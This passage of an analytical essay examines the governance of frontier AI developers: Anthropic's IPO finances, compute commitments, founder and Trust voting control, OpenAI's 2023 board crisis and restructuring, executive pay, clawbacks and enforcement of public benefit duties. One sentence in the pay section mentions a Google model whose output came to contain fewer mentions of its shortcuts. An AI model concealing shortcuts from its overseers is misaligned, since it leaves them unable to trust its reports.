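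Leaders would have to count some of that harm directly. At 3%, a firm would accept the $15 billion cost if it weighted other people's losses at a little under a fifth of its own. At 20%, the weight would have to be more than two-thirds. The directors of a public benefit corporation must give such losses some weight, but the law lets them decide how much. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else.

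In practice, nobody can measure a one-percentage-point change in the chance of an unprecedented disaster. An executive who thought the delay would cut the risk by only a tenth of a point would value the delay at $4.3 billion to society, less than its $6 billion cost, and could release the model immediately in good conscience. The example also leaves out what customers lose when a useful model arrives late, and the possibility that a rival will release an equally dangerous one in the meantime.

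The sums are realistic. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), so $6 billion is about one month's revenue.

### Contracts, investors and staff

Computing is the largest expense. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. It may have to pay for some of this capacity even if it doesn't use it.

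Press totals are lower and differ from one another. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion for leases, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave about $800 billion. Reporters counted different sets of contracts, and Anthropic's own total rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in eight days.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", when discussing its ability to meet its compute commitments. A leader who delays a model therefore risks losing revenue that the company needs to meet those commitments.

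Shorter contracts would make it easier to stop, but they are expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company, quoted by Rijo, attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year deals, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Amodei has said that Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Planning this way leaves a margin that protects the company if demand is weak, but a voluntary delay would use it up.

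Investors also price each funding round partly on growth, so a developer that is about to raise money has more reason to avoid delay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in late May 2026. Investors can make funding depend on a developer's structure as well as its growth. When SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025, it kept the right to cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

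Staff who hold shares have a stake in the next release as well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many were loyal to him or thought the board had behaved badly, but the dispute had also put the share sale in doubt. At Anthropic, staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

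Public companies also face pressure to meet earnings targets every quarter. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel looked for an effect on safety in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), using American workplace injury records. Firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates roughly 5% to 15% higher than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The firms with higher injury rates had also cut discretionary spending, and their employees had heavier workloads.

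This is the best evidence that the pressure Anthropic now faces can harm people, but it concerns falls and machinery accidents at ordinary firms. Managers at an AI developer may take a catastrophic risk more seriously than the risk of such accidents.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit

Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anyone who buys the stock has therefore had notice that Anthropic may pass up profit, though the notice does not specify how much or when.

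Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter to show Ortutay how the duty could affect decisions. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed considerations other than price. However, a takeover is a single, visible decision, and a developer's directors would more often face small ones, such as whether to spend another three weeks on testing. The balancing duty allows them to wait but doesn't specify when they must.

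According to Ortutay, shareholders generally don't favour this legal form because it gives the board more power than it gives them. Anthropic nonetheless priced its shares above the expected range, and the sale set a record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors may have accepted the mission, or concluded that it would rarely cost them anything. Mowshowitz lends some support to the second explanation, since he takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does.

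Anthropic may soon face a costly choice. In its amendment of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Meeting that definition would trigger further safety rules.

### Profit caps and windfall pledges

In 2019, OpenAI adopted a profit cap that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. A cap reduces the temptation to gamble on an enormous payoff. It has no effect on a decision whose best outcome falls below the limit, and it does not increase investors' share of the losses from a disaster. Companies can also change the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years.

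In May 2025 Altman told staff that OpenAI would abandon its cap on investors' returns. He argued that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The restructuring that October also met SoftBank's condition. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company in ordinary stock, and a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit may do better under this arrangement if OpenAI has only moderate success, because under the old one it collected mainly after investors had reached their caps. But it will probably do much worse if OpenAI is spectacularly successful, because it would have received everything above those caps.

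In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, for example 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Companies would make this promise before anyone knew which of them would win, when it costs them little because the profits are hypothetical. Once the profits are real, a company's leaders could move them into an affiliate, or reinvest so heavily that reported profit stays under the threshold.

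Anthropic has pledged stock, which it can donate even if its success is only ordinary. Ortutay reports that the company has promised at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. The founders' pledge reduces what they personally gain from a hasty release. But a charity funded by Anthropic stock gets richer when the share price rises, so its managers may also dislike an expensive delay. The OpenAI Foundation's managers may have the same incentive. Donations made after a catastrophe would also do little for its victims.

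### Pay, vesting and reserves

Technology companies usually grant shares that vest over four years, meaning that employees earn the right to keep them during that time. In the invented example, an executive who received such a grant today could sell the last of it a year before the disaster. A longer holding period would prevent this, although executives can weaken its effect by borrowing against their shares or buying financial protection against a fall in the price.

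Competition for staff pushes developers to shorten vesting periods. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must work for six months before any of their shares vest. A developer that made researchers wait ten years for their shares would have to persuade them that its rivals' shares were a worse bet. It could more easily impose the wait on its few top executives, who also make the most important decisions.

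A company can also tie pay to safety, but a safety bonus has little influence when the share price decides most of what an executive earns. Microsoft, which trains its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, has based part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in computer security since 2024. That year its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus after a series of security failures and gave up about $5.5 million. Growth in his stock awards still raised his total pay by 63%, to $79.1 million.

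Bonuses can also be tied to the wrong measure. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, based a quarter of its executives' 2010 bonuses on safety. The rig exploded that April and killed 11 workers, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still described 2010 as its "best year in safety performance" and paid part of the safety bonus, because its formula was based on the frequency and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet. The executives later donated the money to the victims' families. A developer that paid its managers for a low number of reported incidents could likewise reward them despite a serious accident. Staff might also simply report fewer incidents, just as the output of Google's model contained fewer mentions of its shortcuts.

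A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already handed out. American stock exchanges have required one since 2023, but only for pay that rested on faulty accounts, so it would not cover a release that proved dangerous. British rules go further, requiring banks to be able to reclaim a senior employee's bonus for at least seven years, for misconduct or a serious failure of risk management. A similar rule for AI developers would cover the five years in the example. The board would still have to be willing to blame its own executives, and directors who had approved the release would be reluctant to.

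Cash reserves are the simplest tool. According to Parekh's reading of the filing, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. If its computing bills after the first year are spread evenly through the end of 2030, that sum would cover them for about 18 months without any revenue, but leave nothing for salaries. A delay that cost $15 billion would use about 11% of it. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay one model, and its leaders would struggle to blame a lack of money if they didn't. But they could also spend the reserve on growth or rely on it to sign new contracts.

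### Evidence from other industries

Denmark is the best place to study companies with a patient owner, because charitable foundations control many of its largest firms, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish firms borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish firms. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a Danish estimate that such a firm is about six times as likely as others to last 40 years. Founders tend to give a foundation a business that is already doing well, so some of this difference probably existed before the foundation took over.

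In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. The companies performed better financially when the foundation kept its distance, with separate boards and managers who could concentrate on profit. Less interference by owners seems to have gone with better financial performance, which is awkward for AI governance because the OpenAI Foundation exists partly to interfere when safety requires it.

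Founders can also protect a long horizon with supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary stock. Studies disagree about whether this is good for shareholders. Valentin Dimitrov and Prem Jain (2006) examined 178 American companies that switched to two classes of shares between 1979 and 1998, and found that shareholders earned about 23% more than expected over the next four years. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in *Extreme Governance* (2010) that American companies were worth less when insiders held many more votes than their financial stake would give them. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 companies that had listed with two classes of shares during a 15-year period. Seven years or more after listing, those whose founders kept their extra votes indefinitely traded at a significant discount to those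 whose extra votes expired.

These findings can all be true if a founder's control helps for a few years and then becomes a burden. None of the researchers measured harm to outsiders. Mark Zuckerberg's supervoting shares let Meta lose more than $60 billion on virtual reality and related products while investors complained. He was patient, but in pursuit of a product he believed in. Anthropic's founders, who will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, could use that control to delay a dangerous model or to spend even more on computing.

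The evidence on pay is thinner. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013 and found that those that tied executives' pay to social and environmental goals later reduced emissions and gained value. But companies may adopt such pay when they already plan to improve. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that just over half of S&P 100 companies used these bonuses, but that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether an executive had met a demanding target or received extra pay for very little.

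Public disclosure may promote safety better than pay does. Gadinis told Ortutay that the incentive to be open as a public company could be as powerful as Anthropic's special governance, and evidence from American mines offers some support. From 2010, the law required listed mine owners to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners were exempt and found that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, though productivity also fell somewhat. But mines have enough accidents each year for investors to see whether safety is improving, whereas an AI developer could take growing risks for years before anything went badly wrong.

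## Who controls the company and can remove its leaders

Disclosure can show investors that a company's leaders are taking bad risks, but only the people who choose its directors can replace those leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given much of this power to a body that is supposed to put the mission first, instead of leaving it to shareholders. Such a body has dismissed a frontier developer's chief executive only once, at OpenAI in November 2023, and the dismissal lasted four days.

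### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial company, and investors had no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, which gave them a majority.

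On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They wrote that Altman's lack of candour had hindered their ability to do their job, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before the public.

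Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and the directors opened talks with him. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. On Monday almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

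Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

### The review and Musk's lawsuit

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, the lawyers attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. They concluded that the directors who removed him had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required removal. He then regained his seat on the board.

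Toner said in a podcast interview that May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor replied that the review had found no safety concern behind the dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them can't supervise safety, even if their doubts began over something else.

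More evidence came from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, when he already owned a competitor, xAI. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that much of its evidence had come from Murati. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but thought the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. He also said that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis, though Toner disputed his account of her role in those talks.

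Sutskever worked with the staff every day but seriously misjudged how they would react to the dismissal. He testified that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either way.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Altman kept his job and OpenAI kept its new structure.

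### Why a lawful dismissal failed

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they did not control what OpenAI needed to operate. The engineers could resign, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Investors could withhold money, and the employees' planned share sale was already in doubt. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people and machines. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

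Toner and McCauley concluded from this, in The Economist in May 2024, that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A less flattering explanation is that they handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff no evidence, surprised their largest backer and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. If they had shown employees even part of Sutskever's memo, some might have hesitated before signing the letter.

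Better preparation would probably have helped the board, but it would have meant consulting Microsoft, a successor and senior staff in advance. Any of them could have refused or warned Altman. In practice, the board needed the consent of people who had no vote under the company's legal documents.

### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with shares and a charitable budget but little control. It dropped this plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The arrangement that took effect that October gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% and the OpenAI Foundation 26%. But under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, which Stokel-Walker describes, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

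The attorneys general also required that the mission be the only consideration in decisions about safety and security, and that the Foundation's safety committee have the power to halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board. These conditions give state officials grounds to intervene if OpenAI breaks its promises. Nobody outside the company had an equivalent written agreement with it in 2023.

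The main weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect. If the commercial board refused to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation could replace its directors, but many of the Foundation's directors would then be voting to remove themselves. Aprill, the nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did.

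In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He led alignment research at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano knows enough to challenge what executives say about a model, and he has no commercial directorship to protect. But he and Kolter cannot outvote the directors who sit on both boards.

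The conditions may not last. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's seven board seats

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust a few months before the crisis at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter at the close of a 2023 funding round to create Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote that the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board "over time". The Information reported that, at an early stage, the Trust controlled one of five board seats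 and was due to control three.

The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The company has five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
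| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

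*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong published shortly before the offering, lists who held each board seat and who elected them. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. The Trust also fills a fourth seat, which had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

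Narasimhan joined in mid-April, so the Trust's appointees had held all four seats for only a few weeks. The vacancy left three directors on each side, and the charter at the time let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust had the right to a majority, and the trustees could have restored it by filling the seat, but the seat was still empty on 7 October.

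Zinner, who read the final prospectus, notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on their own, one short of a majority.

### How the trustees are chosen

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. In July, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, it stressed that trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity in the company.

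The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth trustee seat was vacant at the time of the offering.

Mowshowitz thinks the four look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of them made their name in AI safety research. They may not need to be specialists to choose good directors, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether management's account of a dangerous model was right.

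The founders helped select the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

Management also keeps some influence over the board's composition. Because the Trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees must also notify Anthropic before they appoint a new trustee, though a right to notice is much weaker than a veto.

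### The founders' share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Successive funding rounds had reduced their ownership to a small minority. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10%, which will fall to about 2% once they have given away the 80% they have pledged.

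Their single Class F share gives them 50.1% of the general vote, however little of the company they own. New stock can't dilute that vote, so it didn't change when the offering closed on 20 November with a final total of 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic warned Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

A majority of the founders who remain in the holding company must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

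After that, ordinary shareholders would fill the three general seats. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so a hostile buyer would need more than one annual election to replace the board. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Who can change or end the Trust

Anthropic said in its first account of the Trust that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found thresholds in the company's charter. Until November 2025, one way to reach the threshold included winning a majority of the founders' voting common stock and a majority of the Series A preferred stock, which early investors had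 bought.

By autumn 2026 the charter had changed and, according to loops, contained no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Delaware law protects the Trust's place in the charter. Shareholders can't amend a charter until the board has proposed the change, and a class of stock gets a separate vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. The directors the Trust elects could therefore refuse to propose an amendment against it, and the trustees could vote it down. Neither defence would help if a separate agreement let outsiders dissolve the Trust or replace the trustees.

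The share offering shifted the power to override the Trust from investors to insiders. In June 2026, before the offering, Fortune reported a paper's finding that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees vote through their Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The founders hold 50.1% of the voting power in general votes, but they also need the employees' support to end the Trust.

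This rule would matter a great deal in a crisis like OpenAI's. Suppose the directors elected by the Trust dismissed Amodei and the staff took his side. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, but Anthropic's could also join the founders in a vote to overrule the Trust. The rule also protects the trustees if employees think the founders have abandoned the mission, because the founders can't overrule the Trust without the employees' votes.

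Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission obtains the Trust's stock. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Google's parent, Alphabet, has no body with a duty to protect an AI mission. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, answers to Google's chief executive. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

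Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of Meta's votes while owning less than 15% of its stock. If Meta's directors dismissed him as chief executive, he could replace them. Elon Musk has similar power over xAI because SpaceX adopted supervoting shares for him before it went public in June 2026.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Whose agreement it would take to remove the chief executive for good |
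| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The commercial board or, if it refused, the Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Trust (four) and the founders (three) | A board majority, provided that the founders and employees did not overrule the Trust |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board, with Page and Brin's acceptance |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk |

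Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders took control of the general vote but left most of the board seats to someone else.

### The dispute over Anthropic's design

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written about the earlier arrangement, objected mainly that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust under rules Anthropic had not published. The company had also never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

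Part of this criticism is now out of date. After the offering, but before the underwriters bought extra shares, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. Both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote, so they can't join other investors to push through a resolution. The Trust can also do more than advise, because the four directors it elects could together remove Amodei.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors. The Trust's rights mean that it is not powerless, but it remains untested, because there is still no public example of the Trust or the directors it elected forcing the founders to do something they opposed. The long vacancy also suggests that the trustees have not hurried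 to secure their majority.

Anthropic justifies founder control by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They set up the company because they feared careless AI development. Their control also makes it much harder for an activist investor or a hostile buyer to change the company's direction.

Anthropic made its best-known sacrifices before the Class F share existed, so they don't show that the founders needed extra votes. It refused the military's terms in February 2026. It also held back its most capable model, Mythos, until it was satisfied with the safeguards, and the founders' letter in the prospectus describes this as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But Anthropic was private at the time, and its investors had chosen to back it. Thousands of new shareholders may be less patient, and the share protects against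 that.

Such insurance depends on the founders' judgement. The same votes would protect them if they became reckless, or if they came to believe that safety required winning the race regardless of the consequences. Popular AI raises the concern that the structure concentrates authority in a small group whose decisions on safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years.

Founder control ends any realistic prospect of ordinary shareholders voting the founders out, though shareholders were never a dependable check on safety, since many of them would benefit from a faster release. The Trust's appointees are still a check on the founders, contrary to what some people argue. The founders elect only three directors and must persuade at least one of those appointees to win a vote on a full board. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, the three founder-elected directors can deadlock the board,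 so how quickly the trustees fill vacancies could matter as much as the voting percentages.

Anthropic's suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Seven companies bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, and Zinner notes that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts affect when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google, for example, still offers up to $10 billion of conditional financing. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured the company. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers and kept about $117 billion from the share sales, so it is less dependent on any one partner than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023.

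Even directors who are free from all this pressure need to know what is happening inside the company. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's governance can protect its promises but can't fulfil them, and that the company's weakest point is monitoring. He notes that insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX knew of the problems well before outsiders did. The directors elected by the Trust are part-time outsiders, so they might not learn of a dangerous decision even if they had the votes to stop it.

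### Does the structure change conduct?

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is the most direct attempt to answer this question. She treats the different legal forms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's changes of form over time, as a natural comparison. She describes these structures using charters, tax filings and financial data, assesses the companies' practices against their missions, and considers how outsiders might enforce those missions.

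Lévesque found that the companies behave similarly when money and mission conflict, despite their different legal structures, which suggests that structure does not matter a great deal. She attributes the similarity largely to the cost of building AI, which forces every developer to keep raising money.

The finding fits OpenAI's history. Its nonprofit board had more legal independence than almost any other in the industry, but it lost to the company's staff and investors within days. The finding fits Anthropic less well, because the company lost government business by refusing the military's terms. But Gadinis argues that Anthropic sells trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers, so its restraint may also be good for business. By contrast, xAI depends heavily on advertising and earns more when people spend longer with a less constrained chatbot. Any difference in how the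 two companies behave could therefore come from who their customers are rather than from what their charters say.

A researcher comparing three companies can't separate the effect of legal form from the effects of leadership, customers and timing. The companies also chose their own structures, and founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose a restrictive one. Nor can anyone observe what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary corporation. Lévesque published her report on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so she couldn't test how the new founder share and the Trust work together in a public company. Her evidence shows that a company with an unusual charter still needs money, but it is much weaker evidence that charters make no difference.

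### Who can enforce the purpose in court

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case Gadinis describes. The court held that directors of traditional corporations must instead act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization".

Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Under Delaware's statute, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Before its offering, Anthropic's shareholders would have needed 2%, a stake worth about $30 billion at the offer price. They now need about 24,100 shares at $83 each, which a wealthy individual or a campaign group could afford. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so the 2% rule applies to it,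 and few shareholders other than the Foundation and the largest investors could meet it alone.

Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A board that read the safety reports, discussed them and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard. Directors also owe no duty under the statute to the people the company's purpose is meant to benefit. Someone harmed by a model could sue over the injury, but not over the board's failure to weigh their interests.

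A company can also abandon its public benefit purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one if its board and a simple majority of its voting shares approve, unless its charter requires more. A separate body such as the Trust adds some protection beyond the legal form, because the directors it elects can refuse to propose the change.

OpenAI's purpose has stronger potential enforcers, the attorneys general. Because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, they can go to court over the misuse of its charitable assets without owning a share. They can also rely on the conditions that OpenAI accepted in 2025. Unlike Musk, they don't have to prove that they were personally misled as donors. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and they can't act on a breach until they find out about it.

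## Who decides to train, release or halt a model

Attorneys general and part-time directors take no part in the ordinary decisions about a model, such as whether to start a large training run, let staff use the result, sell it or stop work on it. Each of these decisions needs someone with a decision right, the recognised authority to make, veto or reverse it. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Developers assign decision rights mainly in their safety frameworks.

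### How a safety framework works

A promise to be careful with dangerous models commits a leader to very little, because the leader still decides which models are dangerous and how much care they need. A safety framework settles some of this in advance. The company sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and staff test new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further with it, and a named person or group decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Most frameworks also contain exceptions.

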